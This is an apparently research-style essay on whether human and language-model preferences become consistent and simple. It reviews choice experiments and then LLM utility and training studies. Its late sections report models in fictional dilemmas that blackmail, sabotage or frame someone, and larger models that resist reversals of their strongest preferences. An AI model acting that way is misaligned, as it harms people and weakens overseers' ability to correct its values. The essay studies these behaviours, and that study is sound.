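Someone who stops making inconsistent choices after losing money may only be avoiding further losses. To find out whether people regard such choices as mistakes, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, dropped the broker and asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules, including transitivity. If a subject accepted a rule, it determined one of her choices, possibly for real money; otherwise she made that choice herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, in case people simply agreed to everything.

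Eighty-three per cent of the subjects accepted transitivity, and 11 per cent accepted its opposite. The subjects then chose among lotteries that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43 per cent broke it at least once. Across all six rules, people who accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time and people who declined it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could have been due to chance.

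Finally, the subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
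| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

"Other" covers subjects who did both, or who changed their choices without removing the conflict. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the rule that an option chosen from three should also be chosen over either of the others alone. The agent with the circular job preferences breaks this rule if it takes J2 when J1 is available and J3 when J1 is not.

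When their choices violated transitivity, subjects changed the choices to fit the rule in 27 cases and dropped the rule in only two. Stochastic dominance was the most popular rule, with 90 per cent acceptance, but subjects left about half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved. They may have been tired, since they left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost a dollar, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Leaving a conflict unresolved is therefore weak evidence that someone is content with it.

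The changed choices are open to doubt as well, because people may go along with whatever rule is on the screen. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the results one rule at a time and found that transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules that subjects favoured over their opposites when revising their choices. The comparison for transitivity rests on very few people, since hardly anyone accepted the opposite rule and then broke it.

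Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test for irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Those who had accepted and broken the rule changed their choices to fit it in 21 per cent of conflicts on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect replicated, but people still left most of the choices that broke the rule unrepaired. Half the participants had initially accepted the opposite rule, which suggests many of them did not fully understand what they were accepting.

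The results were weaker for rules about mixing one lottery with another, perhaps because people find it hard to see how their choices break these rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested one such rule, independence, on 500 people online. Participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with the rule and 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often, so changing choices to fit a rule is not a reliable sign of careful thought.

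Nielsen and Rehbeck's method could reveal only local repairs, because subjects dealt with each conflict separately and nobody checked whether a revised choice broke another rule. One participant said the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make and switched all of them to follow the rule, so this person's repair changed only close calls.

### Do the repairs last?

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, using the same five investment plans in several formats. If a student's choices were circular, the researchers invited the student to rank the plans involved, or to tick a box if they did not want to. If a student answered the same question differently in two formats, the researchers asked whether the answers ought to match. They repeated the whole procedure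 with 237 of the students two to four weeks later.

Over the two sessions, these 237 students ranked the plans in 73 per cent of the 591 circles they faced and refused to in the rest. They made conflicting answers match in 46 per cent of cases. When asked to reconsider answers that already matched, they changed only 2 per cent, so they were evidently not changing answers just because someone had asked about them.

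When students were asked why they had revised conflicting answers, they said in 46 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for consistency, because they think the questions helped students understand their preferences better. But someone whose wants have changed may not have been mistaken about what they wanted before. The second reply fits someone forming new preferences at least as well as someone discovering existing ones.

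The repairs only partly lasted. A student could have at most three circles, one for each format in which circles were possible. The average fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, was back at 0.8 when the second began, and then fell to 0.2. Conflicts between formats followed a similar pattern. Students began the second session with fewer of these conflicts than they had at the start of the first, even if the sums of money were now different, so they had learned something general rather than just remembering their old answers. But they still needed to repair most of their circles again.

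The students made the same choices in both sessions 68 per cent of the time before revision and 72 per cent afterwards. Removing conflicts at random should not have increased this agreement, so the rise suggests that revision brought them a little closer to stable preferences.

One kind of conflict was as common at the end as at the start. In about 14 per cent of cases, students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had turned down a safe plan to reach them. This comes close to violating Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that options passed up earlier should not affect later choices. But the students did not seem to be following Thornley's or Petersen's rule, since having turned down the safe plan made some choices bolder and about as many more cautious.

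### Gaps and circles in the same people

The students who refused to rank their options may have been repairing their preferences by withdrawing judgments. In 46 per cent of the refusals they said that they did not know which option they preferred, in 14 per cent that ranking was too hard, and in only 15 per cent that the options were equally good. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such answers could come from circular preferences, from gaps or from lack of effort. They left the students' original choices unchanged and so still counted a circle. But a student who no longer stands by any of the three choices in a circle has withdrawn them, much as the agent with the four jobs withdrew its close calls. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to choose one lottery from each set, so they could not register a gap. Both experiments may therefore understate how often people give up a judgment without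 replacing it.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps and circles in the choices of 154 people, who were not asked to reconsider them. Each person divided a budget among three assets 50 times at varying prices. Only 20 people were fully consistent. The other 134 each had at least one direct conflict between two choices, such as picking portfolio 1 when portfolio 2 was cheaper and picking portfolio 2 when they could afford portfolio 1. Twenty-five of these 134 also had longer circles that contained no direct conflict.

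Dembo and colleagues interpret the direct conflicts as failures of completeness and the separate longer circles as failures of transitivity. On that reading, gaps are very common, and about one person in six has both gaps and circles. The direct conflicts resemble what the sweetening test would reveal. Someone with no preference between two portfolios might choose the first even when the second would leave money over, and another time choose the second even when the first would. But an accidental choice or a change of mind would look the same in the data.

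Most of the conflicts wasted little of the budget, and their number was again a poor guide to how much was wasted. The median person wasted at most 3.6 per cent of the budget through inconsistency. About one person in twenty had more than nine million distinct circles, yet only about one in twenty could have wasted more than 16 per cent. For all but four people, the budget adjustment that removed the direct conflicts also removed every longer circle, so repairing the direct conflicts would usually have been enough.

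### Orderly values from an arbitrary start

People can reach consistent values without having a reason for them. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec documented a pattern they call *coherent arbitrariness*, in which people's valuations depend on an arbitrary starting point but are orderly relative to it.

With the four jobs, this pattern might start when a recruiter happens to ask the agent whether it would give up $12,000 a year for one more free evening a week. The agent adopts that figure and values two evenings at $24,000 and three at $36,000. Since each step from J1 to J4 costs only $10,000, it ranks the jobs J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J1. If the recruiter had said $8,000, the agent would have ranked them in the opposite order, and no broker could exploit either ranking.

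The agent's later answers are consistent and follow a short rule, a fixed price per evening, but the agent took that price from a stranger's question. Someone who saw only those answers might conclude that it had thought hard about the value of its time. Consistency and simplicity are therefore not enough to show that an agent's choices rest on a principle it has reason to accept. A better test is whether it would arrive at the same values from a different starting point.

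Loomes and colleagues note that the effect of arbitrary starting points on prices can persist in repeated markets, so ordinary trade may not correct it. In experiments on preference reversal, then, prices that agree with choices may still be arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues conclude that if people do not reliably know what they like, we cannot assume that voluntary trade makes them better off.

### From gambles to values

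The subjects in these experiments had little reason to defend their original choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects earned about $14 on average, half of it for turning up, and those who switched lotteries gave up nothing they had cared about for long. Someone who gives up a moral conviction may lose much more. The subjects' readiness to change lottery choices for the sake of transitivity is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a conflict between values such as loyalty and fairness. People may try harder to be consistent in ethics, since they systematize their morals more than their tastes, as Ngo observes, but they may also defend each moral judgment more stubbornly.

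Many of the rules in these experiments were also hard to object to, whereas in ethics the principle is often the doubtful part. When Carlsmith's imaginary respondent finds that her four answers about utopias and lizards conflict, she can give up any one of them. The experiments do not show which one people would give up.

None of these experiments offered people a simple principle to replace their judgments. Transitivity allows all 24 strict rankings of the four jobs, so a person can accept it without deciding what matters in a job. To test whether people would adopt a simple principle, a researcher could show them a rule such as "more pay is better", list the judgments it would overturn, and let them choose between the rule and the smallest change that would make their judgments consistent. The existing experiments show that people often repair inconsistencies, but provide little evidence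 about whether they prefer simple values.

People may also feel more pressure from the experimenter when the choices are ethical. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the main methods for testing whether people regard axiom violations as mistakes involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Students have little reason to be ashamed of choosing an odd lottery, but they may well want to look principled when asked about harm or fairness.

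The gap between accepting a rule and following it seems more likely to carry over. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects broke the rules they had accepted at least as often as the rules they had declined, although the rules were short and the choices came within the same hour. A person's stated moral principles may be an equally poor guide to what they do. General opinions about circular preferences were also a poor guide to people's choices. Before making any choices, Benjamin and colleagues' students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Among those who took part in both sessions, 54 per cent said they could imagine feeling that way, but their answers barely correlated with the number of circles in their own choices.

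## Do the values of language models become more coherent or simpler?

Ngo offered his account of value systematization mainly as a forecast about AI systems, and experiments on language models now bear on parts of it. Testing the account requires checking separately whether a model's preferences are consistent, whether a short rule generates them, and whether the model repairs conflicts by itself. As the four jobs showed, preferences can be consistent or simple without being both. If a model's preferences are both, its developers may have made them so.

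### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter whatever it stands for.

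Since the answers varied, the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for noise. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 50 per cent when the average utilities are equal and 84 per cent when the fraction is 1.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas coin tosses would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all its options has complete preferences without being decisive.

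The experiment could not have detected preferential gaps. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whichever order the options came in. The researchers counted this as indifference, which improved the fit of their utility functions. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way, and the forced choice included no option for reporting a gap.

A low rate of circles can also hide a systematic fault. Among the twenty jobs, the agent's old habit produces a circle in only 18 of the 1,140 possible triples, because the three jobs in a circle have to be neighbours on the pay scale. With 500 jobs on the same pattern, the agent would have hundreds of circles for a broker to find, but only about one triple in 40,000 would form a circle, and a utility function based on pay alone would predict 99.6 per cent of the choices.

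### Seven versions of the same statement

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when an option gets slightly better or worse. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, the versions of a statement about a generator might range from a poor generator to an excellent one. Another model then had to put each set of seven statements in the intended order. Of the 146 sets, 100 passed this check and two similar ones.

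The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, twenty times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gave a curve of seven win rates. If a model prefers a good generator to a holiday, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the holiday, so the curve should never fall as the generator improves. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve that never falls monotone. They also tested whether each curve had a statistically reliable trend.

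| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

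When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. So if a model picks the good generator over the holiday but the holiday over the excellent generator, its preferences usually form a circle.

Scale did not predict coherence. The standard GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, slightly outdid the standard GPT-5.4 even when the latter used reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. This evidence against an effect of scale is limited because only the GPT-5.4 family was tested in several matched sizes.

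Reasoning helped more than size did. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning produced more monotone curves than either larger version without it. But the gains were much smaller for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse with reasoning.

Some of the gain may also come from flat curves. A curve that stays level never falls, so it counts as monotone, but it has no trend. In all six models, reasoning made reliable trends less common, and Opus 4.6, which had the most monotone curves, had a nearly flat average curve. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the worst generator should be chosen over an asteroid impact every time. But flat curves make the share of monotone curves an uncertain measure of how well a model tracks small improvements.

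The measure is also strict, because a single fall stops a curve from counting as monotone. Even a fall from 50 to 48 per cent does so, though it doesn't show that the preferences are circular. Across all the models tested, 59.5 per cent of curves were monotone. If falls occurred independently, that would mean about one step in twelve was a fall.

Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest monotone curves for personal freedom and religion, and suggest models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but only three of the hundred ladders were about personal freedom and one was about religion.

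### What a fitted utility function can miss

A utility function fitted to a fixed list can reproduce every choice on the list and still miss this failure. Suppose a model ranks the four jobs by pay, so that the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 account for all six of its choices. Suppose it also prefers J2 with a week's holiday added to the original J2, but prefers J3 to this improved J2. Its preferences then form a circle: improved J2 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 ≻ improved J2. The original utilities could not have revealed the circle, because the improved J2 was not on the list.

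Adding the improved job to the list may not expose the problem either. A ranking by pay, with the improved J2 just above J2, can account for nine of the ten resulting pairs. A utility function that allows for noise will still fit well, with the remaining choice counted as a chance error.

The ladder data also show, on a larger scale, that a model can respond to improvements in general and still get many particular comparisons wrong. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula in which each step up a ladder raises the log-odds that a model picks the statement by a fixed amount. The formula worked well at predicting choices that were not used to fit it, even for models with many falling curves. In GLM-4.5 Base, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations, position on the ladder helped predict choices for 99 of the 100 ladders, but only 10 per cent of the curves were monotone.

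### One set of preferences or several

A model's pooled answers can form a circle even if its preferences are consistent within each conversation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may draw on several consistent orderings. Suppose a model ranks three of the jobs J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J1 in a third of its conversations, J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J3 in another third, and J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 in the rest. Overall, it then picks J3 over J2, J2 over J1, and J1 over J3 two thirds of the time each.

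A broker could pump this model by starting a new conversation for each offer, but not by making all the offers in one conversation, where the model would stick to one ranking. Reversing one judgment would be an odd repair, since none of the three rankings contains a mistake. The model, or its developers, would have to choose one ranking or find a way to combine the three.

Preferences may also change with the kind of answer a model gives. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared five small open models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with the order of arguments in the same models' longer answers. The values inferred from the two were weakly correlated. Even the values inferred from long answers with different numbers of arguments agreed poorly. Further training to suit human preferences made the models slightly more consistent. The order of arguments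 is an indirect measure of what a model values, but the result is a reason not to assume that forced choices reveal what guides a model elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether they do for open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

### Do short rules generate the choices?

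A model could pass every test of consistency and still have a separate, unexplained utility for each outcome. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest more structure. When they varied the amount of a good, the utilities often followed the curve a ln N + b, where N is the amount and a and b are fixed for each good, so each doubling of the amount adds the same utility. If ten goods all follow this curve, twenty numbers are enough to give the utilities of ten amounts of each good, which would otherwise take a hundred.

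The numbers a and b can still be arbitrary. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Counting all lives equally would be simpler, because it would use one curve for every country. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A model may endorse a principle that does not describe its choices, like the people who accepted transitivity and then broke it.

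Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. An agent that does this needs no separate judgment about each gamble.

The result closest to Ngo's forecast concerns means and ends. Researchers used twenty small scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched those calculated from their possible outcomes. The match became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Both results are as expected if larger models value some situations as means. However, the researchers compared different models and did not observe a single model turning an end into a means.

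Some short rules also leave an agent open to exploitation. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum due in n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its immediate value. If k is 0.1, an agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, but prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. After a year it will prefer the $1,000 and may pay to switch. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would switch. Still, the choices of larger models fitted this curve better than those of smaller ones, so greater size does not seem to favour the simple rules that would keep an agent consistent over time.

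Researchers can also find a short description of a model's values that the model itself does not use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) takes the thousands of values that the company's model Claude expressed in 300,000 conversations and reduces them to four axes, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigour. Positions on these axes summarise how models differ, but they do not show that Claude derives its values from four principles.

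### Correcting cases and teaching reasons

Developers who dislike a model's choices can train it on examples of the right choice or try to teach it why that choice is right. This is similar to the agent's decision between patching judgments and changing the habit behind them.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two kinds of repair. They trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and tested them in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

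| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third sets, the model behaved well in every example. The sets differed mainly in whether its answers explained its behaviour, so the fall in misbehaviour from 15 to 3 per cent is good evidence that including the reasons helped. Training on advice worked as well as the best of the other sets with far less data, although the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma in the advice examples. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose to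 19 per cent.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in an audit of general misbehaviour. This comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, since the advice also covered more varied situations. The advice also consisted of particular cases, each with its own explanation, rather than a bare principle.

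Kutasov and colleagues also taught a model general principles more directly. They trained it on documents about *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Neither the documents nor the stories dealt specifically with blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training.

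This supports teaching principles, but not necessarily simple ones. The constitution is a detailed document that relies heavily on judgment in context, not a simple rule like "more pay is better". The models were also still somewhat inconsistent after the training, giving different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought. That would make sense if a model has several sets of values and the training changed one more than the others.

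Other work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on how widely such corrections generalise. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models. A narrow repair can evidently carry over to new instances of the same fault, but Kutasov and colleagues' audits tested for a broader effect, better behaviour in general.

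Mazeika and colleagues also corrected preferences case by case. They trained a small model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. But the new questions paired outcomes from the same list of 373, each of which appeared in dozens of questions. The model could therefore have matched the assembly's choices by learning its ranking of the outcomes, without learning any principle behind it.

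### Would a model repair itself?

In all these training experiments, developers chose the fault, the examples and the standard of success. The experiments show how developers can change a model's values, which is one of Grace's routes to coherence, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a model would change its own values.

The reasoning results come closer to repair, because the model itself works out its answers. But it reasons about each choice without seeing its other answers, so it may avoid some conflicts but can't find one and decide what to give up. Qiu and colleagues have models revise sets of answers together, but towards whatever is most predictable under a prior model, which doesn't necessarily remove circular preferences.

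One result suggests that models might resist large repairs. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were less inclined to accept reversals of their strongest preferences. This reluctance resembles Ngo's conservatism, and might lead a model to choose a small patch over a rule that overturned much of what it valued. But the experiment gave the model no reason for the reversals, and it might respond differently if it recognized that its preferences were circular.

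Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their own conflicting answers and let them make revisions, but none of these experiments did this with a model. A researcher could do it with the ladders by showing the model that it chose the good generator over the holiday, the holiday over the excellent generator, and the excellent generator over the good one, then letting it change an answer, withdraw one, adopt a general rule or leave the conflict alone. The researcher would also have to ask it to reconsider answers that did not conflict, to check that it was repairing the conflict and not just changing its mind whenever someone questioned it.

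Even a sincere repair might not last. Most of the circular preferences of Benjamin and colleagues' students returned within weeks. A language model normally starts each conversation with the same parameters, so its old preferences will return in the next conversation unless it can store the revision or its developers train on it.
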